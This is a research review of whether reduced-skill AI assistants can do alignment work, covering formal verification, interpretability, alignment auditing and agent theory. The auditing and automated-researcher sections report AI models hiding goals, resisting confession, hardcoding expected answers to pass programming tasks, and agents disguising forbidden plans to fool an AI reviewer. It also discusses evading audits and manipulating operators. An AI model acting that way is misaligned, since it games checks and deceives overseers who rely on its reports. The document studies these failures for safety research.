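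People who must judge a proof for themselves need to be convinced by it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical basis of a theory in physics. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company held back the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered what to do with it. Before releasing it, the committee "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

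### What AI can already prove

Bursuc and colleagues tested how well language models write verified programs, a task they call vericoding. The model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. If the checker rejects the answer, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually for up to five attempts in total. Of the benchmark's three languages, Dafny and Verus pass many proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean leaves more of them to the model.

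| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The models wrote the programs easily but had more trouble with the proofs. For one group of tasks, the team also gave them a plain-English description of the program's purpose, which did not improve their results. This is some evidence that an assistant can do this work without knowing the program's purpose, although an assistant helping to write the specification would need to know it.

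These tasks were small, and most need fewer than 100 lines of code. The models are also more than a year old, and progress was already fast. On an older benchmark, where the program is already written and the model only has to complete the proof, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Opus 4.1. Newer tests are closer to ordinary software work. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses one, Dalek Bench, in which a model completes or repairs proofs in an existing codebase.

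The largest recent results are in mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI released its Astra model's solutions to ten problems, each open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that the accompanying Lean files contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, so the checker had confirmed every step. In September OpenAI announced a solution by an unreleased model to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. According to OpenAI, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

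On 6 October OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven. This is a rough guess, because OpenAI has not published the failures and some of the results came from outside the standard procedure.

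Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results in the 700 AI mathematics manuscripts OpenAI published had a Lean formalisation. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable but worried about serious errors among the rest. The first errors were found within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign that invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the other two, and revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

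A research group that used such an assistant for alignment would face the same choice as OpenAI. It could accept only what the assistant had formalised and wait longer for results, or it could have experts read the rest. Expert review is slow, and reviewers may miss a bad argument because it is well written.

### Proving the wrong thing

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a certain statement, but not that the statement says what was intended. Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of the successful answers in their benchmark and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The proofs were valid but established something other than what was intended, even though nobody had tried to mislead anyone.

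The same gap appears when an AI translates a written proof into Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

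Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean files and found similar differences. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker and has a different proof. They say the Lean files show that the theorem is true but leave the written argument unchecked, and they do not say that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two separate proofs.

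Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is in general harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case, and people can still compare a particular theorem with its translation. *Unit* (2026) describes a proof checker that makes this comparison easier by reporting which definitions a proof relies on and where, though it presents these reports only as evidence of a match.

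For a safety guarantee, a mismatch between two proofs matters much less than a mistake in the formal statement. If the statement correctly specifies that a system cannot leave its sandbox, the guarantee stands even if the accompanying paper is nonsense. But someone has to read the statement and decide whether it is correct. An assistant that writes both a specification and its explanation could persuade the reader to accept a specification that is too weak, and the checker would then approve a proof that guarantees very little. An assistant's persuasion skill would be most dangerous at this point in the agenda, so removing it would do the most good here.

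### Attackers and people

Some specifications require knowledge that a reduced assistant may have lost. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating software from one programming language to another and proving that the new version does the same thing and lacks certain kinds of security flaw. The world model has to specify what an attacker can and cannot do, and the proof is only as reliable as this description. They note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

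Writing the list takes knowledge of attacks but little skill at carrying them out. If the specification says that an attacker may send any message, the proof covers all possible messages, and nobody has to invent the one that would do the damage. The assistant does have to know that an attacker may also get in through heat, radio signals or the power supply. Textbooks cover this, and an assistant like Opus 5, which finds many software flaws without any cyber training, would probably know most of it, though an assistant whose makers had filtered the subject out of its training data might not.

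The same method can replace some knowledge of people. The world model can allow a range of pedestrian behaviour instead of predicting what each pedestrian will do, and the verifier then has to show that the car is safe for all of it. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, takes half a second to react and slows by 5 metres per second every second. It travels 5 metres before reacting and 10 while braking, so stopping in time is guaranteed only for people who are at least 15 metres ahead when they step out. To guarantee a stop within 3 metres, the car would have to slow to about 3.5 metres per second, a jogging pace, whenever someone stood that close to the kerb. With better predictions of pedestrian behaviour, it could drive faster past most people, but the guarantee would then depend on those predictions being right.

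Harm is harder to specify formally. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure might match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail once a capable AI optimises for it. A specification that forbids manipulation would be especially hard for a reduced assistant to help write, because an assistant that knows nothing about persuasion could not define manipulation well.

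### Is the open world out of reach?

The main objection to the agenda is that formal proofs will never cover the systems people worry about. Verifying even simple properties of ordinary software is laborious. A large neural network has no readable design from which a proof could start, and the world it acts in may be too complex to model accurately enough for a proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that verifying a neural network itself is often unnecessary. Nobody can write down exactly what it means to recognise a pedestrian, but engineers can specify that the whole car must not hit one. In other cases, researchers might extract the procedure a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that they can verify. The supporters also point to tasks that need no model of society, such as building a computer that provably nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser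 that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

Proponents of formal verification say a model can deal with the complexity of the world by including its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, the guarantee is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. A robot that takes one step per second would need an error rate below about one in 8.6 million to keep the guarantee at 99% for a day. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that people can analyse formally, and cites work in which researchers could measure a learned model's error. Such a measurement would provide a value for ε, but it may not hold in other settings.

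Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to seize control would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This seems right, but the model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can inspect. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This has an advantage over testing because critics can examine the assumptions, but it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

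The objection is therefore strong against a general guarantee for an AI assistant that talks to the public, but weak against proofs about software, hardware and the barriers around an AI system. Progress in automated proof does little to change this, because a faster prover cannot establish whether the world model is accurate.

### Scores

| Skill | Score | Stage that sets the score |
|---|---|---|
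| Persuasion | 1 | Choosing the question |
| Cyber | 1 | Choosing the question |
| Strategic | 0 | None |

The persuasion score reflects specifications that mention harm or manipulation. Knowledge of people helps in writing these, and human authors can supply it. Adoption also takes some advocacy, because someone will have to argue for the expense, but work on the proofs can go ahead in the meantime. Delaney, Guest and Williams (*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, 2024) found that only 2 of 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 belonged to "safety by design", the category that includes formal proofs. They did not expect the companies' incentives to improve much.

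The cyber score is 1 because only proofs of security properties need a description of the attacker, and a security engineer can write that description once and reuse it in many proofs. A score of 2 would be reasonable if the most important proofs are about containing a hostile AI, since the AI is then the attacker.

Formal verification scores 0 for strategic skill on the narrow definition, because a proof that covers every move an opponent could make does not require predicting which one it will choose. On the broad definition it would score at least 1, because someone has to plan how to divide a long proof into hundreds of smaller statements in an order that works.

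## Mechanistic interpretability and other experiments on models

When researchers can't prove why a neural network behaves as it does, they have to experiment on it by examining its internal parts or altering it. Most of the daily work is programming and statistics, which an assistant with reduced persuasion, cyber and strategic skill can still do. The work becomes harder for such an assistant when researchers are studying deception or manipulation.

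### From a behaviour to its cause

A language model passes each token of its text through a series of layers. After each layer, the model's state at that token is a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers train a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a combination of features. There may be tens of thousands of features, nearly all of them inactive at any moment. The activations x are then roughly

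x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where fᵢ is how active feature i is and dᵢ is the direction in which it pushes the activations.

Suppose researchers want to know why a model flatters its users. They collect prompts that produce flattery and similar prompts that don't, and look for features that are more active when the model flatters. With 16,000 features and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 800 would pass by chance, so the researchers have to correct for the number of tests. They then guess what a promising feature represents, such as praise for the user's work. To test whether it causes the flattery, they change the activations from x to x + αdᵢ while the model is running, where dᵢ is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. A negative α suppresses the feature. If suppressing it reduces flattery and doesn't change other behaviour, they have found part of the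 cause. They may then trace a circuit, which is a group of connected components that produce the behaviour.

| Step | Kind of work | Removed skill it may need |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a behaviour | Judgement | Long-range planning, on the broad definition of strategic skill |
| Find features or circuits | Coding and statistics | None |
| Form a hypothesis | Judgement | Knowledge of persuasion or hacking, if the behaviour involves them |
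| Intervene on the activations | Coding | None |
| Measure the change | Statistics, and judgement where someone has to grade text | The same knowledge as for the hypothesis |

### Agents that label features

AI agents can already carry out much of the middle of this process. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature does to the model's output, and how the two are connected. In their example, a feature responds to "cat" and "kitten", and amplifying it makes words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely.

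To test a description of what activates a feature, a language model writes prompts that should activate it and near misses that should not. Coverage is the share of the matching prompts that do activate the feature, and rejection is the share of near misses that leave it inactive. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × coverage × rejection / (coverage + rejection)

A vague label such as "animals" would do badly on rejection, and one that is too narrow, such as "Siamese kittens", would tend to miss other things the feature responds to. On 100 features of a small Google model, the agent scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. Its descriptions of the features' effects scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for an earlier method.

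A language model graded the descriptions of effects and connections, so the results depend partly on its judgement. Liu and colleagues asked two interpretability researchers to rate the descriptions of connections for 40 features without seeing the model's scores. The researchers agreed with the model's pass or fail decisions 95% and 92.5% of the time. This supports using AI graders for features in general, but it is little evidence about features connected with manipulation.

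*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a similar loop. An agent writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 matched controls, scores its label on seven measures, and revises the label up to four times. In one case, it replaced a label about technical troubleshooting with one about informal French, which the original label had missed. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the agent's model, a revised label came out best for 83% of features. This is only slightly above the 80% expected by chance if the original and all four revisions were equally good.

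### A feature that responds to manipulation

Suppose an assistant has to label a feature that is most active on three texts. One tells a woman that her friends don't really understand her, another advertises an offer that supposedly ends in ten minutes, and the third is an email from someone claiming to be a relative who needs money today. The assistant guesses that the feature represents manipulation. It writes 12 manipulative texts and 12 honest controls that resemble them, such as a reminder that the pharmacy closes at six.

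The feature activates on 10 of the manipulative texts but stays inactive on only 7 of the controls. Coverage is 0.83 and rejection is 0.58, for a score of 0.69. Liu and colleagues require at least 0.8 on both, so the label fails. The five controls that activated the feature all mention a deadline, and the two manipulative texts that didn't activate it do not. The assistant changes the label to "pressure to act quickly" and writes new texts. This time the feature activates on 11 of 12 matching texts and stays inactive on 11 of 12 controls, for a score of 0.92.

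The assistant then amplifies the feature while the model advises someone buying a used car. If the model urges the buyer to sign today, the feature helps it apply pressure. If the model warns about pushy sellers, the feature probably helps it recognise pressure, and suppressing the feature could make the model less safe. A label based only on the texts that activate the feature would not distinguish these cases. Among features with reliable descriptions of both what activates them and what they promote, Liu and colleagues found that the two differed in meaning 70.7% of the time.

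Nearly all of this work requires knowledge of manipulation but little skill at it. The assistant has to know that false deadlines are a common trick and that honest people also mention deadlines. It could take its manipulative texts from collections of scam emails and sales scripts instead of writing them.

Skill matters more when the manipulation is subtle. If an assistant can write only crude examples, a feature that responds only to crude manipulation may seem to cover manipulation in general. Researchers who relied on that feature to detect manipulation would miss a model that misleads people by choosing which true facts to mention. People could write subtler examples, though more slowly, but neither they nor existing collections could supply examples of a trick that nobody has noticed yet.

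The two labelling studies can't show whether knowledge is enough, because both used general-purpose models that still had their persuasion skill. A direct test would give the same features to an ordinary assistant, a version without persuasion skill, and a version without the skill but with a handbook on manipulation. If removing the skill worsened performance only on features connected with manipulation, and the handbook closed the gap, knowledge would be enough. In the experiments on filtering out biology, the filtered models did well when the prompt contained the relevant passage, which offers some hope that the handbook would work. But those experiments tested questions of fact, and recognising subtle manipulation may depend more on practice.

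### Auditing a model that hides something

An alignment audit checks a whole model for unwanted behaviour, often without the auditors knowing what that behaviour is. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents that do parts of this work. One builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs it correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Another holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. It found 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted, though people had to read through its transcripts.

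The third agent investigates a model that researchers trained to hide a goal. It found the goal in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when Anthropic pooled findings from many runs. Three of four human teams had succeeded at an earlier version of this task. A single agent tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. This is a failure of research judgement and is not obviously connected to any removed skill.

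*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether talking to a model that won't admit to something requires persuasion. It uses 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and extra training not to confess. The behaviours include flattering users, deferring to them when they are wrong, and steering conversations to make them emotionally attached. The investigating agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and could make ten guesses about each model it investigated.

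Using only ordinary chat, the agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours. It reliably found flattery and the encouragement of emotional attachment, because the models displayed both in ordinary replies. So an auditor can sometimes detect manipulative behaviour just by reading what a model writes, though the planted behaviours were probably easier to spot than those of a model trying hard to manipulate people.

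The most helpful tools exploit the way language models generate text, which takes no persuasive skill. One sends the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. Another makes the model write the user's next message, and a third forces its answer to begin with chosen words. When a second model generated many varied inputs for these tools, the agent's success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

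One subject model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. But when the tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the output included users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

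Interpretability tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly against confessing. One model cheated at programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. The agent saw features about the input and output of programming problems, which pointed directly to the cheating, but it kept asking generic coding questions. Anthropic's earlier study had found interpretability tools important for discovering its model's hidden goal, so their value seems to depend heavily on the model being audited and on how well the agent uses them.

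A subject model that tries to defeat an audit would better test the auditor's strategic skill. The models in AuditBench resist confessing, but nobody trained them to notice an audit and behave well until it is over. To catch a model that does this, the auditor has to work out which clues would reveal the test and remove them, which means reasoning against an opponent. Reading activations may reduce the need for this reasoning, because a model probably has less control over its activations than over its answers.

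### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, reports the largest experiment with AI doing this kind of work. AI agents tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), jailbreaks and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). The agents worked by training models and only sometimes examined the models' internals.

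Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. After another AI checked the code, the agent trained the subject model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents shared their results and tried again for up to 48 hours. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use benchmark data for training.

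On each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to perfection that the method covered:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that work on every benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. The evaluation also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

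Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on each of the ten faults. The top methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours, and the team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

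Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not see how their ideas performed and improve them. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored attempts. Among 150 equally good methods, measurement noise alone would make the top one look about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. These figures also exaggerate the difference, because the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal was only 20%.

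Quartz reported that Anthropic withheld cyber training from Opus 4.8, yet agents running on the model reduced both jailbreaks and prompt injection. This is encouraging for the use of assistants with reduced skills. But the model still has some cyber skill, so the result shows only that this work does not need the level that special training provides.

The agents also rarely needed to write persuasive text. About 74% of their methods used the subject model's own answers as training material. In another trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public datasets. This training closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, though Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit.

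Removing knowledge could do more damage. When the team took away the survey of earlier research, the agents' score on sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the loss is uncertain. But the drop suggests that filtering papers on deception and scheming out of an assistant's training data, as Anthropic's data-filtering researchers proposed, would make the assistant worse at alignment research unless it could read those papers later.

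Removing persuasion skill might help with checking. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score. In eight, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the AI reviewer. One agent planned to copy a benchmark's style and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the disguised plans reached the top three, but a more persuasive agent might have fooled the reviewer more often.

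### Choosing the experiment

In Anthropic's study, people had already made the most difficult choices by deciding which faults mattered and which benchmarks measured them. The agents only had to raise a score, and much alignment research starts without one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many important tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so an automated programme could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor AI notice. A reduced assistant might run every experiment correctly and still measure the wrong thing.

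In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without a fixed benchmark. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Opus 4.8, then asked original authors to review the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to interpretability. The other concerned detecting when tables of data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate computing power for experiments.

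The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing setups and produced complete papers. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. David Africa of UK AISI, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". He also objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied.

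The agents started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' early ideas. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too soon and never started again from scratch. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human experts, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

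Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred approach and knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tabular data with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw mostly the same failures. They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its help with frontier AI research, so a restriction meant to make AI safer also hindered measuring what AI can do.

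Anthropic's study contains some contrary evidence. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the results were about the same. Agents may therefore need little help choosing a method once they have a good measure of success, but this does not show that they could choose the measure. Opus 4.8 did well in one study and badly in the other, so the difference in results probably comes mostly from the task.

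Conceptual choices do limit what an assistant can do alone, as the objection says, but ordinary assistants with all three skills also make these choices badly. Removing persuasion or cyber skill would probably do little harm by comparison. But an assistant without long-range planning would probably do worse than the agents, whose poor use of time and money and failure to start over were partly planning failures.

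### Scores

| Skill | Score | Stage that sets the score |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 1 | Doing the work |
| Cyber | 1 | Doing the work |
| Strategic | 1 | Doing the work |

The persuasion score reflects the search for deception and manipulation, where the assistant needs to know the techniques and some skill would help it write realistic examples. Finding most other features and faults requires neither the knowledge nor the skill. A reader who thinks interpretability is mainly for finding manipulation could reasonably score persuasion at 2.

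Cyber skill gets a 1 because studies of prompt injection or hacking-related features require knowledge of attacks. The rest of the agenda needs ordinary programming.

The strategic score is 1 on the narrow definition, because anticipating an opponent helps mainly in audits of models that try to avoid detection. The score should rise to 2 if the models being studied in future routinely try to avoid it. On the broad definition the score is already 2, because deciding which experiments to run and when to abandon them takes long-range planning.

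## Conceptual theory of agents

The conceptual theory of agents, often called agent foundations, uses definitions that are meant to apply to any agent, including AI systems that nobody has built yet. It has almost no experiments like those in interpretability, where researchers can test a hypothesis by altering a network and watching what changes. Much of the theory concerns agents that try to outwit each other, so the field is a good test of whether an assistant can study strategy without being good at strategy.

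### What the agenda studies

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, particularly when other agents can predict its choice. Textbook models place the agent outside the world, receiving observations and sending back actions. Research on embedded agents drops that assumption, because a real AI system is a program running on a machine inside the world it reasons about, and its actions can change that machine.

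Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. It is hard to define for an agent that pursues goals, because being switched off usually stops the agent from reaching them. In 2024 Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, reported in *LLMs for Alignment Research* that even some of the idea's strongest advocates thought progress on it had stalled.

Logical uncertainty is an agent's doubt about a mathematical statement it has not yet had time to work out. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes one way to handle it, called logical induction. The agent gives every statement a price, as if the statement were a share that pays 1 if true. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with limited computing time could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

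Research usually starts from an informal puzzle. Researchers then propose a definition, prove something about it, and try it on imagined cases. adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, describes the aim as removing confusion, with mathematics as a tool. Rob Bensinger replied that his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had run into puzzles about self-reference as soon as they tried to sketch how to align an advanced AI.

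The last step is common in philosophy. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on whether AIs can do human-like philosophy, gives the example of defining knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief but doesn't know the time, so philosophers have to revise either the definition or their judgement of the case.

### Two programs that read each other's code

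In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Whatever the other player does, each does better by defecting, so both defect and get 0.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a version of the game in which the players are programs that can read each other's code before playing a single round. Earlier theorists had found a program, CliqueBot, that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so no opponent can exploit it. But Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that an irrelevant change to one program's code, such as an added comment, ends the cooperation.

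Barasz and colleagues prefer a program they call FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Arithmetic can express such claims because programs and proofs can be coded as numbers. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is not obvious, because each one's choice depends on proving something about the other. It may seem that this circularity would make both proof searches fail and both programs defect.

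### The derivation

Löb's theorem, published in 1955, states that if the axioms prove □P → P (if P has a proof, then P is true), they also prove P. So even axioms that prove only truths cannot prove □P → P for a statement they don't already prove.

His argument uses a sentence Q that is equivalent to "if Q has a proof, then P". Suppose Q has a proof. Then "if Q has a proof, then P" has one too, and so does "Q has a proof", because any particular proof can be checked within arithmetic. These give a proof of P. The same reasoning can be carried out from the axioms, so they prove "if Q has a proof, then P has a proof". By assumption they also prove "if P has a proof, then P", and therefore "if Q has a proof, then P". This is equivalent to Q, so Q has a proof, and by the reasoning above so does P.

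Now let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The axioms prove each of these steps:

1. □A → B, because the second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first will.
2. □B → A, for the same reason with the roles exchanged.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
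4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from the first three steps.
5. A and B, by Löb's theorem.

Both programs therefore find the proofs they are searching for and cooperate. Each step uses ordinary logic, and none requires guessing what a cunning opponent might try.

A real program cannot search for proofs forever. Critch showed that two FairBots that consider only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Levine includes the question of how high the limit must be among the open problems for mathematicians.

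### Choosing the rule

The derivation doesn't explain why anyone should choose FairBot's rule. A more generous-sounding rule is to cooperate unless there is a proof that the opponent will defect. Two programs that follow this rule defect against each other, because the same derivation works with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out what happens when the generous program meets a FairBot with the same search limit, a problem open since 2022. In the proof system they specify, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite choices. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the generous program cooperates.

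Barasz and colleagues also criticize FairBot for cooperating with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because FairBot gets 2 when it could safely get 3 by defecting. Their improved version, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it also proves that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot passes this test and CooperateBot does not. The search for this second proof has to use slightly stronger axioms, because proving that FairBot defects means proving that FairBot's own search fails, which requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent.

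Whether a good agent should exploit CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, is a question of judgement, not mathematics. Barasz and colleagues argue that it should, using a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect friends, and the virus can stay mild or mutate into something worse. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it. Most readers share that judgement, but an assistant that didn't could follow every proof in the paper and still prefer the wrong program.

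### Strategy as a subject and as a skill

A researcher can prove theorems about strategy without being a good strategist. In 1913 Ernst Zermelo proved that in chess either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw, but his proof doesn't help a player find a good move. The FairBot proof doesn't require a good strategist either, because the opponents are short programs that an assistant can read in full, and they don't change their behaviour in response to being studied.

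An assistant could replace some strategic imagination with calculation. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, programs whose choices depend only on what they can prove about how the opponent treats them and certain simpler programs. An algorithm can compute the result of any match between modal agents, and two of the paper's authors wrote software that does so. An assistant could test a new rule against thousands of opponents instead of guessing which would beat it.

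Parts of the agenda involve no opponent. Levine presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt on how to recover an agent's beliefs about cause and effect from its choices. Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, one that can work only in patients with a certain gene and one that can work only in patients without it. An experimenter varies the share of patients with the gene and tells the agent what it is. If the agent switches to the first treatment when the share passes 40%, it must consider the two equally good at that point. If a and b are the success rates the agent expects in the patients each treatment suits, then 0.4a = 0.6b, so the agent treats the first as 1.5 times as effective as the second.

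The agenda also has little to do with people. Barasz and colleagues warn that their results have no direct implications for humans, whose ability to read each other is only slightly like reading source code. An assistant with no model of humans could follow nearly all of this work. Garrabrant would see that as an advantage, though he was uneasy about systems that reason about agents of any kind.

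However, researchers often find good concepts by imagining how an agent would exploit a bad one. One of the paper's programs, JustBot, cooperates with any opponent that it can prove would cooperate with FairBot. Against every modal agent, JustBot makes the same choices as FairBot, so no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that isn't a modal agent could cooperate only if its opponent's code is exactly FairBot's, and otherwise defect. JustBot would prove that this program cooperates with FairBot and would therefore cooperate with it, while the program would defect. Someone who had tested JustBot only with the algorithm would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

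Some theories that aren't about conflict also involve exploiters. Logical induction is defined by the requirement that traders cannot exploit the reasoner by betting against its beliefs. The usual argument against a rational agent having circular preferences is that an agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each exchange and end up with the item it started with and less money.

Most of these exploiters are simple. The definition of logical induction covers all traders of a certain kind at once, much as a security proof covers every message an attacker could send, so nobody has to predict a particular trader. Finding JustBot's exploiter takes more imagination, but it resembles an ordinary search for a counterexample, with no hidden information, time pressure or adaptive opponent. Removing an assistant's skill at negotiation or war games might or might not damage its ability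 to find exploiters. Researchers could test this by giving an ordinary assistant and one without those skills the same set of flawed rules and counting how many each breaks.

### Concepts that involve people

Most of this agenda does not deal with people, and corrigibility is the main exception. An AI that leaves its off switch alone but talks its operators out of using it is not corrigible in any useful sense, so a full definition of corrigibility has to include a definition of manipulation.

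Carlsmith uses manipulation as his leading example of a concept that advanced AIs will have to extend to new cases, including some that people cannot understand. He suspects that there may be no objectively correct way to extend such concepts. People would still want the AI to extend them in the way people would endorse after reflection, and teaching it to do so may be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

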